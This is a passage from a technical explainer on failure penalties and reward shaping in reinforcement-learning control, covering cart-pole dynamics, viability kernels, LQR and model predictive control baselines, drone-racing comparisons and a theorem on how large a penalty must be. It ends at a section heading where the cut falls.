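# Reward shaping for constraint satisfaction in learned control policies

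## Learned controllers, rewards and the limits they must respect

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. Engineers define a score, let the machine act, and use an algorithm to adjust the controller to raise the score, rather than specifying what the machine should do in every situation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists games, robotics and data centre cooling among the method's uses.

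Most machines also have limits. A car must stay on the road, a walking robot must not fall, and a drone must not touch the wall. A common way to impose such limits is through the score. When the controller breaks a limit, it loses points, or the attempt ends immediately and it can earn no more. Engineers use this method on machines that can break themselves or hurt people, so it matters whether the lost points keep the machine within its limits or only make it break them less often.

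### A cart, a pole and a score

A small textbook problem introduces the vocabulary. A cart runs along a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. The hinge has no motor, so the only way to keep the pole up is to push the cart left or right. In *Cart Pole*, the version in the widely used Gymnasium software library of practice tasks, the cart may go 2.4 metres either side of the centre and the pole may lean 12 degrees either way. *fehu*, a copy of the task for the OCaml programming language, lists the physical settings: a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole 1 metre long, a push of 10 newtons, and a new decision every 0.02 seconds.

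At each step the controller receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing) and picks a direction to push. The rule that turns these numbers into a push is the *policy*, a term used here interchangeably with "controller". A learned policy is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of numbers adjusted during training.

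One attempt at the task is an *episode*. It begins with the cart near the centre and the pole nearly upright. If the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre or the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from upright, the controller has failed and the episode ends, which is called *termination*. Otherwise, the episode ends after 500 steps, or ten seconds. Gymnasium calls this *truncation*, and it does not count as a failure.

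After every step the environment outputs a number called the *reward*, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*. Gymnasium's default reward is 1 for each step, so a perfect episode has a return of 500. This scheme has no penalties, so a controller that drops the pole at step 100 only misses the 400 points it could still have received.

Gymnasium also offers an older scheme that gives a reward of 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the controller fails. A plain sum of these rewards is −1 whether the pole falls at step 10 or at step 400, so maximizing it does not favor the later fall. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, failure at step 10 adds −0.91 to the return and failure at step 400 adds −0.018, so delaying the fall improves the return. The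 discount factor therefore determines how far ahead rewards still noticeably affect the return.

Designers can also penalise failure directly. *Towards self-organized control* (2021) trains controllers for the same cart with a reward that falls from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its edges, and with a *failure penalty* of −100 on the step that ends the episode in failure.

The machine and its limits are the same under all of these schemes, but the returns differ, and the training algorithm only raises the return. A controller can earn a high return and still break the limits. For example, Gymnasium registers an average return of 475 as the threshold for its task. A controller that balances for all 500 steps in nine episodes out of ten, and fails at step 250 in the tenth, averages exactly 475.

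### What counts as respecting a limit

Researchers use several standards to judge whether a controller respects its limits, so a controller that fails in one episode out of ten may meet some and not others. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank these standards by strength in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that covers both control theory and reinforcement learning. The strongest is the *hard constraint*, which must hold at every step. The next is a bound on probability, which allows a small chance of violation. The weakest level covers methods that only encourage compliance. Brunke and colleagues include both penalties in the objective and the *cumulative constraint*, a ceiling on the expected total cost of an episode, at this level.

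A bound on the probability of a violation needs a stated period. If the cart stays within its limits with probability 99.9 per cent at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it stays within them for all 500 steps is about 61 per cent. Wachi and colleagues define the stricter version, a joint chance constraint, which bounds the probability of even one unsafe step in the whole episode.

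A cumulative constraint, which limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode, is easy to mistake for a cap on the probability of any violation, but the two can accept different controllers. For example, a cart might be treated as unsafe beyond a line at 2 metres on its track, with the episode continuing after it crosses. One controller crosses the line for a single step in every episode, so it averages 1 unsafe step per episode. Another crosses in only one episode out of a hundred but then stays out for 200 steps, so it averages 2. A budget of 1.5 unsafe steps per episode accepts the first controller, even though it violates the limit every time, and rejects the second. A 5 per cent cap on the probability of any violation does the reverse.

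Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of a violation, but the reverse does not hold. Wachi and colleagues set out why the first limit implies the second: the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees a violation in at most 1 per cent of episodes, but it also rules out some controllers that would have met the 1 per cent target. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise explain that, for robots, a suitable cost can imply a bound on the probability of collision, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

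If the episode ends at the first violation, the violation count can only be 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of failure. With discounting, the average no longer equals that probability. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 400 counts as only 0.018, so a discounted budget of 0.01 would allow a controller that fails at step 400 in more than half of its episodes. A budget of exactly zero avoids this problem, since a discounted sum of violations is zero only if there are none.

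The timing of violations also matters. A reinforcement learner starts out pushing more or less at random and drops the pole many times before it learns to hold it. A failure penalty can't prevent those early falls because the learner has to incur it before it can affect behaviour. In a simulator the falls only use computer time, but on real hardware they can destroy robots, so Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) treat safety during training as a separate problem in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns a model of the machine and uses it to train a safety filter, a separate component that replaces a dangerous action before the machine executes it. On a cart-pole task and a simulated walker, the method cut failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods.

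Violations by the finished controller are a separate problem from violations during training. Many robot policies train entirely in simulation and then move to hardware, as Mestres and colleagues did with a humanoid and a small drone. Crashes in simulation do no harm, so what matters is how often the real robot crashes, in conditions the simulator only approximates. According to Mestres and colleagues, standard algorithms don't guarantee safety either during training or after deployment. A reward can at best shape the final policy, so it should be judged by how that policy behaves.

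### Still on the track and already lost

The *failure set* is the set of states that the controller must never enter. For the cart, it contains every state with the cart beyond 2.4 metres or the pole beyond 12 degrees. The designer chooses this set, and a careless choice can make a useless policy count as safe. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), a cart-pole state was unsafe only if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was also more than 0.3 from the centre on the same side. The safest policy the method found let the pole drop near the middle of the track, which never broke this rule.

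Even with a well-chosen failure set, there is a harder problem, because some states within the limits still lead inevitably to failure. For example, the cart may be standing still at 2.2 metres, 20 centimetres from the right-hand end of the track, with the pole leaning 6 degrees to the right and tipping further at 1 radian (57 degrees) per second. This state breaks neither limit, but the cart has to move right to get under the pole, and there isn't enough track left to catch it.

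Work on balancing robots offers a way to check this. In the linear inverted pendulum, a standard simplified model, a body's centre of mass accelerates away from its point of support in proportion to the distance between them. *Koopman DCM* (2026), a paper on legged balance, describes the part of this motion that grows without limit and ends in a fall unless the controller acts on it. This part is the position of the centre of mass plus its velocity divided by ω, a constant that depends on gravity and height. *Dynamic Mobile Manipulation via Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation of a Wheeled Humanoid* (2023) states that a standing person can recover as long as this quantity lies within the length of the foot.

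The cart obeys the same equation, with the track in place of the foot. Write x for the cart's position, v for its velocity, θ for the pole's lean in radians and θ′ for the rate at which the lean grows. For a uniform pole 1 metre long and small angles, ω is √14.7, or about 3.83 per second, and the quantity to watch is

ξ = x + ⅔θ + (v + ⅔θ′) / 3.83

ξ changes at the rate ω(ξ − x), so the controller can bring it down only by getting the cart to the right of ξ. Once ξ is greater than 2.4, the cart would have to leave the track to do this, so ξ keeps growing whatever the motor does, and soon the cart or the pole crosses its limit. In the example, ξ is 2.2 + 0.07 + 0.17 = 2.44, so the controller can no longer prevent a violation.

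A state can be lost even when the pole is not leaning. If the cart is at 2.2 metres and rolling right at 1 metre per second, with the pole upright and not turning, ξ is 2.46. Braking tips the pole to the right, and the cart then has to move right again to catch it. The test is lenient because it assumes unlimited motor force. With only 10 newtons available and 12 degrees of permitted lean, some states that pass the test are also lost.

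The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that has five states. States 1 to 3 are viable, state 5 is a crash, and in state 4 the ship has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. Where random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no state is safe forever, so Eisele and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires that some policy can keep the system out of the failure set for a fixed number of steps with high probability.

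This is why a rule that only forbids crossing a limit is not enough. Imagine a supervisor that vetoes any push that would put the cart past 2.4 metres, or the pole past 12 degrees, on the next step. With the cart at 2.2 metres and the pole tipping, it vetoes nothing, because both pushes lead to a permitted state. The same holds for some steps after that, until every available push breaks a limit. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case, in which a requirement to stay out of the failure set at each step can eventually become impossible to meet. The controller has to stay inside the viability kernel, whose exact boundary is unknown for most real machines.

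Rewards are useful here because the return adds up all the rewards that follow a state. A penalty at the limit therefore also lowers the return from states that lead there unavoidably, and nobody has to map the kernel first. The discount factor determines how much of the penalty reaches those earlier states. At 50 steps, or one second, before the crash, a factor of 0.99 leaves 61 per cent of the penalty, while a factor of 0.9 leaves 0.5 per cent.

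### A change of goal

Engineers use "reward shaping" for almost any term they add to a reward. In the strict sense, it means potential-based shaping, which adds terms to speed up learning without changing the best policy. A failure penalty, however, can change which policy is best. Suppose a cart earns 10 points for ramming the right-hand stop and can earn nothing else. If ramming also incurs a penalty of 3, it is still worth 7 points, so the best policy is to ram the stop. With a penalty of 20, the best policy is to stay away. The larger penalty changes the goal, as the designer intended, because it exceeds the reward for ramming.

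The designer wants the highest return among controllers that never fail when failure is avoidable, but the algorithm is told to find the highest return, minus penalties, among all controllers. Massiani and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a large enough penalty gives the two problems the same solutions, which is a much stronger result than merely encouraging compliance. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found controllers that met their constraints and did better than algorithms designed for constrained problems.

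But their proof applies to the best possible controller in a world without randomness. Training produces a neural network that only approximates that controller, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty keeps such a network safe. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues still call it an open question how to learn policies that stay within their limits under unknown disturbances. A controller trained on such rewards can reliably stay within its limits only if the penalised problem has a safe solution, training comes close enough to that solution, and the solution remains safe under conditions that the training did not include.

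## Hand-designed controllers that ignore the boundary

Engineers balanced poles and flew drones with hand-designed controllers long before they trained neural networks to do it. They derived these controllers from the machine's equations, often without accounting for the edge of the track or the position of a wall. It makes sense to build one as a baseline before choosing a penalty. If the baseline finishes a test without leaving the track, the test is too easy to show that a penalty keeps a controller on it.

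A baseline can also show that learning isn't worth the effort. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) compares two common learning algorithms with model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead using a model of the machine. With both sides tuned, the planner had the lower cost on four of five problems. On a cart and pole with slight noise in the cart's velocity, the planner's cost was 101.4, and the better learned controller's was 103.5 after more than three hours of tuning and training. A learned controller had the lower cost only on a track with friction and bumps that the planner's model left out (96.3, against 104.2 for the planner).

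They also propose a way to find this out in about nine minutes, without training anything. An engineer simulates the ordinary planner next to one that is given every future disturbance in advance. If the advance information barely lowers the cost, the existing model is good enough. If it lowers the cost a lot, the engineer checks whether the model's errors follow a pattern that a learner could pick up. When small random disturbances changed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of tipping, advance information lowered the cost a lot, but the errors had no pattern and neither learning algorithm beat the planner. These comparisons concern cost, not how often a controller breaks a limit.

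The choice of baseline matters when evaluating how well a learned policy stays within limits. Some hand-designed controllers have no term for the boundary, while others have a safety margin that an engineer added, such as a lower top speed. Model predictive control can include the limit in the calculation that picks each action. A learned policy may beat a controller with no boundary term and still lose to one that plans around the boundary.

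### A cart that drifts off the end

The simplest way to keep the pole up is to push the cart in the direction the pole leans, and to push harder the further it leans and the faster it tips:

F = k₁θ + k₂θ′

Here F is the force in newtons, and k₁ and k₂ are fixed numbers, called gains, that the designer picks. This is a reduced form of the PID controller, which responds to an error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. PID controllers also do most low-level flight control on drones, according to Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) in *How to Train Your Quadrotor*. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the track has no friction and the motor can supply any force up to 10 newtons, not only full pushes left and right.

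*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a set of simulated machines for comparing controllers, gives the equations of motion for the frictionless cart. The pole's angular acceleration depends on its lean, its rate of tipping and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or speed. A pole therefore balances as well on a rolling cart as on a stationary one, and a controller that measures only the pole can't detect that the cart is moving.

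The act of catching the pole is enough to set the cart rolling. For small angles and a 1-metre pole, the motion obeys

x″ + ⅔θ″ = gθ

where x″ is the cart's acceleration, θ″ is the pole's angular acceleration and g is 9.8 m/s². Suppose the cart and pole both start at rest, and add up each side until the pole has settled upright. The θ″ term contributes nothing, because the pole isn't turning at the start or at the end. The speed the cart has picked up therefore equals g times the accumulated lean. With k₁ = 27.9 and k₂ = 6.8, which bring the pole upright smoothly in about a second, a starting lean of 0.05 radians (3 degrees) accumulates to 0.02 radian-seconds. The cart ends up rolling at 9.8 × 0.02, or about 0.2 metres per second. The pole is then upright, the force is zero, and nothing slows the cart down.

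At 0.2 m/s the cart takes 12 seconds, or 600 steps of 0.02 seconds, to cover the 2.4 metres from the centre to the end of the track. The standard episode stops at 500 steps, so this controller earns a perfect return and counts as safe. At 0.3 m/s, which takes a starting lean of a little over 4 degrees, the cart runs off the end after 8 seconds, at step 400. The cart runs off before the episode ends only if it moves faster than 0.24 m/s. The controller has the same defect at lower speeds, but only a longer test or a wider range of starting positions would expose it.

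A better controller could avoid this failure. When the pole is upright and the cart is moving at 0.2 m/s, the quantity ξ from the previous section lies only 5 centimetres ahead of the cart, so by that test recovery is possible until the cart reaches about 2.35 metres. A small sensor fault makes the drift worse. If the angle reading is off by a thousandth of a radian, the controller holds the pole at a slight lean and the cart accelerates steadily, running out of track in about 17 seconds even if it starts from rest at the centre.

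### A pull towards the centre

The standard cure is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR. The designer picks a target state, here a stationary cart at the centre with the pole upright, and sets weights on the squared distance from that target and on the squared force. The method then finds the gains with the lowest total cost for a linear approximation of the machine. With a weight of 1 on the cart's position, 1 on the force and nothing else, the result for this cart is approximately

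F = x + 2v + 30θ + 7.7θ′

The gains on the pole are close to the earlier ones. The terms for position x and speed v are new. They push a cart that is right of the centre further right, which is the correct direction because the push tips the pole to the left, and the cart then follows the pole back towards the centre. Under these gains, a cart that passes the centre at 0.2 m/s travels about 17 centimetres out and comes back.

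This fixes the drift, but the controller still doesn't use the 2.4-metre limit, so its gains would be the same for a track of any length. The position cost is 5.71 at 2.39 metres and 5.81 at 2.41 metres, which is no greater a rise than over any other two centimetres nearby. If the cart starts at 1.8 metres, rolling outwards at 1 m/s with the pole upright, it reaches about 2.46 metres, 6 centimetres past the end. Even a cart standing still 3 centimetres from the end goes over it, because the regulator first pushes it outwards.

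A designer can respond by raising the weight on position, or by tuning the gains as if the track ended at 2 metres. Either change adds a margin by hand, and how well that margin works depends on which starting states and disturbances the designer tried. Within that range, the regulator can tolerate a fair amount of error in its model. Yuan and colleagues gave an LQR a model with badly overestimated physical parameters, and it still balanced the pole. When they changed the length of the pole, the LQR's performance fell less than that of ordinary learned policies. It had no such advantage when they added random noise to the force.

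### Planning with the limit inside

Model predictive control (MPC) can enforce constraints such as the cart's 2.4-metre limit. At every step, it searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over a short horizon, rejecting any sequence whose predicted states break a constraint. It carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again.

The horizon has to be long enough for this to help. The previous section described a cart at 2.2 metres whose pole was tipping too fast to catch. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead, or 0.2 seconds, can still find plans that stay within both limits for that long, even though every plan from that state eventually breaks one. Designers therefore require the plan's last state to lie in a set from which some known controller can stay within the limits indefinitely. That set is a part of the viability kernel that the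 designer can compute.

The model must also be accurate. Brunke and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that had to stabilise itself without crossing a diagonal line. They gave a linear MPC a model in which the drone's mass and moment of inertia were 150 per cent of their true values. The planner therefore underestimated how sharply full thrust would move the drone, which quickly crossed the line even though the optimisation included the constraint.

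They then gave the same wrong model to a planner that also estimated its own error. The planner used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, trained on 800 recorded state-action pairs from 80 seconds of flight. It stabilised the drone and kept it clear of the line by a margin proportional to the 95 per cent confidence interval of its predictions. The planner calculates this margin from data, whereas an engineer adding one by hand has to guess its width.

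A related method, tube-based MPC, guarantees that the real machine stays within its limits as long as all disturbances and modelling errors stay within a bound the designer assumes. As Brunke and colleagues explain, a second, simpler controller keeps the machine within a fixed distance of the plan, and the planner tightens every limit by that distance.

Without such tightening, a controller can violate a limit even when its model is nearly right, because the optimal plan often runs exactly along the limit, where any disturbance can push the system over. *MPC4RL* (2025), a software package that tunes MPC by reinforcement learning, includes an example in which the best operating point lies on a bound. The untrained planner steered to the bound and violated it. After about 20 training episodes, it kept a distance from the bound, and the violations stopped once a correction term in its model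 slightly exceeded the average disturbance. Here a penalty for violations did teach a controller its margin, but training adjusted only a handful of parameters in a planner that already contained the limit.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much data each approach needs. On the cart, the planner with the Gaussian process reduced its violations with far fewer training examples than a learned policy with a safety filter, although the two eventually performed about equally well. The learned policies needed around 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the accuracy the planner had before any learning. Much of the planner's advantage came from starting with a reasonable model. In another test, a drone had to follow a path that ran outside its permitted region, so no controller could both follow the path and stay inside the region. The Gaussian-process planner gave up some accuracy and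 met the constraints, while a linear MPC with the wrong parameters violated them more.

### Song and colleagues' drone race

The best-known comparison of learned and hand-designed controllers near a physical limit is *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023). It tested a learned policy against two of the strongest model-based controllers of the time. Each controller flew a small quadrotor through seven gates as fast as possible, and hitting a gate counted as a failure.

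One of these, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to keep the drone at the planned place at each moment. The other, contouring control, follows a path with no timetable and balances progress along it against distance from it. *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021), which introduced this controller, notes that the path only has to be smooth, even if the drone could not fly it exactly.

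The learned policy had no path or timetable to follow. Its reward at each step was the number of metres the drone had moved closer to the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. Finishing the race added 10 points and a collision subtracted 10, so a crash cancelled out ten metres of progress and also lost the drone any reward it could still have earned.

Song and colleagues designed all three controllers with the same simple, "nominal" model of the drone. They then flew each in simulation from 50 random starting positions, with a 40-millisecond delay and random changes to thrust and drag. They repeated the test on a more realistic aerodynamic model that none of the controllers had used, then flew a real drone. The results below give the share of successful flights and the average lap time.

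| Controller | Nominal model | Realistic model | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking | 44%, 4.92 s | 0% | 0% |
| Contouring control | 76%, 5.03 s | 20%, 5.34 s | 50%, 5.54 s |
| Learned policy | 100%, 5.14 s | 100%, 5.26 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

On the nominal model, the faster a controller flew, the less reliable it was. The tracking controller flew the fastest laps but failed more than half the time, because a time-optimal plan always uses all the available thrust and leaves none for correcting errors. On the real drone, it crashed immediately after launch. The learned policy was about 0.2 seconds per lap slower than the tracking controller and never failed in simulation.

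### The objective or the optimiser

The learned policy could have won because reinforcement learning is a better way to search for a controller, or because the policy was optimized for a better objective. Song and colleagues ran two experiments to separate these explanations.

In the first experiment, a reinforcement learning policy learned to follow the time-optimal trajectory with the same cost function and weights as the MPC. It tracked the trajectory less accurately than the MPC on both the nominal and the realistic model. It still flew clean laps of 4.9 seconds on the nominal model, and like the MPC, it performed worse on the realistic one. Reinforcement learning was therefore the weaker optimiser in this task.

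The other experiment used the same learning algorithm to train two policies, one to follow the trajectory and the other to make progress through the gates. Neither trained with random variation in the drone's physics, so such variation cannot explain any robustness. On the realistic model, the trajectory policy failed, while the progress policy passed every gate. It also flew closer to the centres of the gates, which left more room at the edges.

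They also plotted how each controller values different positions in front of a gate. Under the tracking goal, a position is good if it is close to where the drone is scheduled to be at that moment, whether or not the gate's frame is in the way. Under the progress goal, the value drops near the frame, before any collision.

The experiments are good evidence that the objective mattered more than the optimiser. They are weaker evidence about the collision penalty, because the objective that includes it also differs from the other in several ways, such as having no timetable. The −10 penalty may have produced the extra room at the gates, but so may the progress term, which measures distance to the gate's centre and so already draws the drone away from the frame.

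### Slower laps and walls in the plan

The model-based controllers could also be made to fly the real drone reliably, but more slowly than the learned policy. The tracking controller's developers had earlier planned its trajectory with less thrust than the motors could deliver, and Song and colleagues report that it then succeeded in 100 per cent of real flights, with laps of 6.12 seconds. That is 14 per cent slower than the learned policy, which crashed in some of its own flights on the same type of drone. Contouring control also became dependable after an expert tuned it at the track, at 5.8 seconds a lap. For someone mainly concerned with avoiding collisions, the tracking controller with spare thrust was the best of the three.

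The larger gap in the comparison was that no controller treated the gates as constraints. *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero et al., 2024) explains that the older contouring controller instead put more weight on staying close to the path near each gate. This encourages the drone to pass through the middle of the gate, but a large enough gain in progress can still outweigh the penalty for straying from the path. The scheme also needs two extra settings per gate, or 18 in total on this track.

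Their replacement surrounds the path with a virtual tunnel that is wide in open space and narrows at each gate to fit inside the frame. Every plan must stay in the tunnel and end on a closed loop through the gate centres that the drone can fly forever. If the planner has a perfect model and starts with a valid plan, these two conditions guarantee that it can always find another valid plan and that the drone never leaves the tunnel.

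Krinner and colleagues flew the real drone ten times, for three laps each, without a crash, at 5.38 seconds a lap. The older contouring controller, tuned with the same automatic method, succeeded 59.3 per cent of the time, at 5.67 seconds a lap. They had also improved the planner's model with flight data, but a version without that improvement also had no crashes and was only 0.03 seconds slower, so the tunnel probably accounts for most of the gain in reliability. The learned policy from the earlier study succeeded 85 per cent of the time, at 5.35 seconds a lap. Ten flights are a small sample, though, and having no crashes in ten is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as one flight in four.

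For the real flights, Krinner and colleagues replaced the tunnel's hard walls with a steep penalty, because a planner working in real time can't always find a valid plan, particularly when a gust or a modelling error has already pushed the drone slightly past the wall. The penalty is ln(1 + e^(−100h)), where h is the distance inside the wall in metres. It is 0.007 when the drone is 5 centimetres inside, 0.69 at the wall, and 5 when the drone is 5 centimetres outside. The proof covers only the version with hard walls.

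Both the planner and the learned policy relied on penalties, but at different times. The planner recomputes the wall penalty at every step from the drone's measured position. The learned policy was penalised only in training, so its behaviour near a gate during a race depends on how well the network generalises from that training. The planner takes more work. Krinner and colleagues had to keep the solver fast enough, handle its failures, convert its output into commands for the flight controller and compensate for delays.

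Strictly enforced boundaries can also reduce speed. *LOONG* (2026), a system for fast flight among obstacles, keeps its planned path inside a corridor of known free space. If the corridor suddenly narrows far ahead, enforcing this constraint over the whole planning horizon slows the drone too early. *LOONG* therefore applies the constraint only to the first part of each plan, which allows faster flight but with less foresight.

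### What a fair comparison needs

*Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) examines why learned controllers so often beat classical ones in published tests. Its test case is a quadrotor with a fixed arm whose tip must follow a fast-moving target. Earlier studies tended to favour the learned controller in three ways. They optimised only the learned controller for the actual task objective, gave it representative data for setting its parameters, and gave it more information about the path ahead. Any one of these differences was enough to produce a misleading conclusion.

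This applies to the drone race, where the main finding was the difference in objectives. Song and colleagues argue that the difference is inherent in the methods, because classical optimisation can't handle a goal like gate progress and needs a path or trajectory instead. Their argument is fair for progress but applies much less to the gates, since a tunnel fits into the classical method well enough, and most of the difference in reliability disappeared once the planner had one.

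In more recent racing results, the two approaches are about equally fast. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained one policy on a large and changing set of tracks. On the track the earlier studies used, it flew a lap in 5.42 seconds, compared with 5.67 for the older contouring controller and 5.38 for the planner with the tunnel. The last two times are identical to those from Krinner and colleagues' real flights, so the comparison may be between a simulated lap and real ones.

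Green and colleagues' tests of ordinary single-track policies complicate Song and colleagues' explanation. A policy trained on progress has no reference trajectory, which should leave it free to adapt. Green and colleagues added a gate to a track at a point the trained policy already flew through, so it didn't have to change its path. The policy cleared the new gate and then crashed. Another policy turned the wrong way at the first gate of an unfamiliar track, because its training track had turned that way. Policies trained on a single track completed none of the unseen tracks, while the policy trained on many completed 69.8 per cent. Both kinds had lost points for every crash in training, but the single-track policies had in effect memorised one safe route, and the penalty gave them no general ability to avoid gates.

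## How large a failure penalty must be when failure can be avoided

Designers usually choose a failure penalty by intuition. The racing drone in the previous section lost 10 points for a collision, and one of the cart-pole controllers described earlier lost 100 for dropping the pole. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues worked out how large the penalty must be.

The result covers deterministic machines that fail soon after failure becomes unavoidable. From any state outside the viability kernel, failure must follow within some fixed number of steps, whatever the controller does. For such a machine, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller that starts inside the kernel stays out of the failure set. Each of these controllers also earns the highest return of any safe controller, so in theory a penalty above this threshold, however large, does not reduce task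 performance.

### Why a finite penalty is enough

The size of the failure penalty, p, does not affect the return of a controller that never fails. A controller that enters a doomed state, from which failure is unavoidable, must crash within some number of steps, T. Discounting shrinks the penalty, but never to less than γ^T × p, where γ is the discount factor. The controller can collect only a limited total reward in the few steps before the crash. As p grows, the return from every doomed state therefore falls without limit, while the best safe return does not change.

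Once the penalty p is large enough, leaving the kernel is always worse than staying. If a controller leaves, we can raise its return by changing its last action inside the kernel to one that keeps it there, and having it act safely from then on. Every optimal controller is therefore safe, and since safe controllers never incur the penalty, the optimal ones are those that do best at the task.

This works because the penalty is the same for a small violation as for a large one. Suppose instead that a controller gains 1 point for every metre it goes past a line and loses w times the square of that distance. Its best choice is to go 1/(2w) metres too far, which is 1 centimetre for w = 50 and a tenth of a millimetre for w = 5,000. This distance shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. *CSPO* (2026), which concerns limits on average cost, gives the general rule that smooth penalties, such as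 quadratic ones, typically match the constrained problem only as their weight goes to infinity.

### The threshold in numbers

For a controller that acts in discrete steps, Massiani and colleagues prove that the penalty is large enough once it exceeds

p* = [ R_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

T is the most steps for which any controller can delay the crash from a doomed state. R_doomed is the highest reward per step in a doomed state, and the fraction next to it discounts and sums T + 1 such rewards. R_out is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. V_min is the return of the best safe controller from the worst starting state in the kernel. Dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting of the penalty before the crash.

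Suppose a shortcut yields 1 point per step and ends in a crash 20 steps after the controller leaves the kernel, while the safe region gives no reward. R_doomed and R_out are then 1, and R_in and V_min are 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first term is 19.03, the second is 1.01 and γ^T is 0.818, so p* is 20.04 / 0.818, or about 24.5. Without discounting, the shortcut yields 1 point for the step that leaves the kernel and 21 from there to the crash, so the penalty has to be only slightly larger than 22.

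With a discount factor of 0.9, the same shortcut requires a penalty of about 82. If the crash comes after 50 steps instead of 20, the required penalty rises to about 2,150.

The reason is that the penalty comes after the rewards, so it is discounted more. Cancelling a point earned k steps before the crash takes a penalty of 1/γ^k points. The first point on the 20-step shortcut comes 21 steps before the crash, so cancelling it takes 1.23 points at a discount factor of 0.99 and 9.1 points at 0.9. On the 50-step shortcut, cancelling the first point takes 216 points at 0.9. A controller with that discount factor counts the early rewards almost in full, but when it chooses whether to take the 50-step shortcut, a penalty of 2,150 points counts for only about 10.

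In this example, a penalty below the threshold doesn't prevent any crashes. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the 20-step shortcut, the optimal controller crashes every time at a penalty of 80 and never at a penalty of 85. A designer who tried 10, 40 and 80 could easily conclude that penalties don't work on this machine.

The discount factor should be as close to 1 as possible only if staying safe doesn't reduce the reward. The last column of the table shows the threshold when the controller loses 0.1 points per step in the safe region, for example because the motor uses energy.

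| Discount factor | Steps to crash | Threshold, safe region pays 0 | Threshold, safe region costs 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 20 | 22 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 24.5 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 68 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 82 | 92 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 2,150 | 2,360 |

A safe controller accumulates running cost forever, while a crash ends it, so the further ahead the controller looks, the more cost it can avoid by crashing. Massiani and colleagues found the same pattern with a toy robot on a shelf, which loses points until it reaches the far end and gains points while it falls off the near end. As they lengthened the robot's horizon, the penalty it needed first fell and then rose. Their formula gives exactly the smallest sufficient penalty in this example, but in general it gives a sufficient penalty that may be larger than necessary.

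### Rewards that make crashing attractive

The threshold also depends on which states receive task reward. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simplified satellite that has a weak thruster and fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded only the exact target state, at the right height and with no vertical speed, any penalty above zero was enough, because states from which failure was unavoidable received no reward and every state in the kernel could reach the target.

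A second reward gave 1 point per step for being near the right height at any speed. A satellite speeding through that height on its way to a crash now earned points too, and the required failure penalty rose to 111. A third reward subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, which made some safe states score so low that the required penalty was 136. The discount factor was only 0.6 in all three cases, which made the required penalties larger.

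The formula also explains why the standard cart-pole task works without a penalty. The cart earns 1 point per step until it fails, so a cart that avoids failure earns as much per step as one that will fail, and does so for longer. If episodes could last forever, the threshold at a discount factor of 0.99 would be −99, whatever the time to failure, so the optimal controller would keep the pole up even if a crash earned 98 points.

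### Crashes that can be put off

The theorem needs an upper limit T on the time to failure, and many ordinary models don't have one. In the first section's model of the cart, recovery becomes impossible once ξ passes the end of the track at 2.4 metres. If the motor holds the cart still at the end of the track and ξ is 1 millimetre past it, the pole takes about 1.5 seconds to reach its 12-degree limit. If ξ is only a thousandth of a millimetre past, the pole takes 3.3 seconds, and every further thousandfold reduction in that distance adds 1.8 seconds. No single T covers all the doomed states, so the formula gives no finite threshold.

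Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption conflicts with the smooth models that control engineers normally use, but they argue that these models are wrong at the very edge of the kernel. For instance, a pendulum model of walking predicts states in which a fall is certain but takes infinitely many steps. Yet numerical studies of similar models found that a walker that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps. Massiani and colleagues also cite honeybees, which would never touch down according to the equations for how they slow on landing, but do land because their legs reach the surface first.

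This is a reasonable argument for picking a practical value of T, since no real motor could hold a cart's balance to a thousandth of a millimetre. But T then has to be estimated from experience with the machine, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

### From the optimal controller to a trained one

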